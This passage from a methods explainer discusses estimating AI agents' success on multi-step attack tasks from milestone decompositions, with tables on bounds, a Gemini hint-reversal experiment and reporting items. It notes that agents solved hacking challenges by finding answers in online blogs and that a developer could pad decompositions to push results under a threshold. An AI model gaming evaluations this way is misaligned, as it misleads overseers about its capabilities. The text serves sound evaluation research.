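The 26.4% estimate is based on the assumption that the agent would still finish by the shortcut in 4 of every 18 runs in which it doesn't pass the fourth milestone. Three of the four results are above the 15% threshold, but this doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the true rate is, because the options aren't equally good, since an attacker could use the shortcut. The table is more useful for showing that a developer who decided against safeguards would have to defend rejecting both the shortcut and the prepared state.

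Choosing which alternative decompositions to test is another way to influence the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no "correct" multiverse. For example, a developer could add twenty decompositions full of unnecessary steps and then truthfully report that most analyses put its model below the threshold.

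Researchers in other fields have two safeguards against this. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes asking many people for the alternatives, so that no one person can add or omit them selectively. The other safeguard is to settle the list before anyone sees the results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, an AI agent fixes the alternatives for each paper before any agent calculates their results. The agent that fixes them also can't read other people's critiques of the paper.

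### Checking a sample against complete runs

Different decompositions can agree and still all be wrong, for example if every team assumed that the agent would have to steal a password. Complete runs graded only on the outcome don't depend on any list of subtasks. Højmark and colleagues used such runs to show that milestone estimates were often too low. An evaluator can do a smaller version of this check by reserving part of the budget for complete runs.

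Suppose the subtasks give an estimated success rate of 0.1%. If that is right, 100 complete runs have only about a 0.5% chance of producing two or more successes, so two successes would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. A hundred failures would be much less informative, because an agent with a true success rate of 1% fails all 100 runs 37% of the time. The check is therefore good at catching estimates that are far too low, which are the most dangerous kind, but does little to confirm that a low estimate is right.

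When successes are too rare even for this, the evaluator can run an easier version of the task, perhaps with weaker defences or more time. If the product of the milestone rates matches the success rate on the easier version, the list of milestones is probably sound for that version, but the harder version could still have different shortcuts or obstacles.

Someone also has to read the logs of the runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which pass-or-fail scores were misleading. Some agents solved hacking challenges by finding the answers in online blogs. On another set of tasks, a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low. Complete runs can contain errors like these too, so they aren't a perfect standard.

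In the 50-run record, an evaluator who read five of the ten successful runs, chosen at random, would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that skipped the fourth milestone. Failed runs are worth reading to see whether the agent made a mistake, refused to continue or ran into a technical fault.

The longest runs are too long for people to read in full. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe software from AISI and Meridian Labs that uses AI models to divide a run into phases and label each one. Their example is a machine-learning research project in which an agent and its helper agents generated about 13 million tokens. Dividing a finished run into phases is also a kind of decomposition, and analysts can do it in many ways, so the software uses a list of categories that the analyst sets beforehand. The analyst can also rename the categories while keeping their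 definitions, to test whether the labels depend on the wording. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement between AI judges doesn't establish that their labels are correct.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Sometimes an evaluator has only separate test results and can't do any complete runs. The range given earlier for subtasks with equal pass rates can be extended to unequal ones, and it requires no assumption about how the subtasks are connected. If an agent has pass rates p₁ to p_k on k necessary subtasks, all measured over the same set of runs or targets, then

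larger of 0 and p₁ + … + p_k − (k − 1) ≤ end-to-end success rate ≤ smallest of p₁ to p_k

The next table applies the formula to three subtasks and the 15% threshold.

| Pass rates | Product | Possible range | Position relative to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 12% | 0% to 40% | Not settled |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 7% | 0% to 10% | Below |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 39% | 20% to 70% | Above |

In the first row, an evaluator who multiplied the rates would report the agent as below the threshold. But if the same 40% of targets are easy at every step, the agent succeeds on 40% of all targets. In the other two rows, the conclusion is the same no matter how the subtasks are connected.

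These ranges apply to the true pass rates, but measured rates have sampling error. If the 0.1 in the second row came from 5 passes on 50 targets, its 95% interval would extend to 0.22, and the test would no longer settle the question.

The upper bound also fails if the agent can avoid a subtask. In the earlier record, only 9 of the 50 runs passed the fourth milestone, which would cap the success rate at 18%, but the agent finished 20% of its runs. The bounds remove only the assumption about dependence. If the pass rates come from prepared states, the bounds still depend on the transport assumption, just as a product does.

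### Reusing a decomposition on a newer model

A decomposition that passes all these tests for one model may fail them for the next. The information-reuse task from *Beyond End-to-End Success*, by Wei Shao and colleagues, is unusually clear evidence of this, because the same hint helped one model and hindered its successor. The agent had to find a particular value in a small network and use it after a series of other steps. In some runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash never found the value, it kept trying to log in to one service instead of first exploring the others, which were web services.

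The researchers tested this explanation by sending the agent a message partway through. In some runs, the message explained which services were web services and which one was for logging in, but didn't reveal where the value was. In matching runs, the agent got a placebo of the same length with no useful information. The researchers later repeated the experiment with the same messages on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Excluding technical failures left 87 matched pairs for the older model and 91 for the newer one.

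| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, with guidance | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished the task, with placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished the task after finding the value, all messages | 97.6% | 36.1% |

Both effects of the guidance on finding the value are very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show why the guidance hurt the newer model, or why that model so often failed later in the task.

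A developer who relied on the older results could badly misjudge the newer model. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always finished once it had found the value, the developer might reasonably test only whether the next model found it and reuse the old rate for the remaining steps. The estimate for Gemini 3.7 Flash would then be 0.989 × 0.976, or 97%, more than twice the measured 44%. With a different pair of models, the same method could produce an underestimate if the newer model had improved at the steps the developer didn't retest.

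The reversal also matters for hints and prepared states. Evaluators often add guidance to a test to bring out a model's full ability, but the same guidance may make a newer model look less capable than it is.

The list of subtasks may still have been valid, since the agent couldn't use a value it hadn't found, but the pass rates changed and the bottleneck moved. A developer can therefore start from an old decomposition, but it should measure every rate again and do some complete runs to look for new routes. The experiment covered only one task and two models from the same company, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

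### What to report

Readers can judge how much a conclusion depends on the decomposition if the evaluator reports six things. The last column gives each of them for the 50-run record.

| Item | What to state | In the 50-run example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The subtasks, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing results | Six milestones, which the evaluator fixed before the first run |
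| Combination rule | How the results become one figure, and why that rule suits the decision | Count of complete runs that reach the outcome, because the threshold concerns end-to-end success |
| Starting states | Whether the agent began each subtask from its own work or from a prepared state | Its own work throughout, apart from one extra test of the fourth milestone |
| Attempt budget | How many attempts the attacker has, whether targets can change, and what a failure erases | One run; two independent runs would raise 20% to 36% |
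| Alternative split | At least one other decomposition and its result | All six milestones required: 12%. Fourth and fifth merged: 20% |
| Decision | Whether any alternative puts the result on the other side of the threshold | Yes, if the evaluator requires all six milestones |

The first item can't replace the fifth because, as Steegen and colleagues point out, a choice made in advance can still be arbitrary, and readers still don't see what results the other reasonable choices would have given.

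If the decision changes, the developer has to explain why one split is better, apply the safeguards anyway, or collect more evidence, which can take many runs. For example, if the agent's true success rate is 20%, the evaluator needs about 340 complete runs to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 15%.
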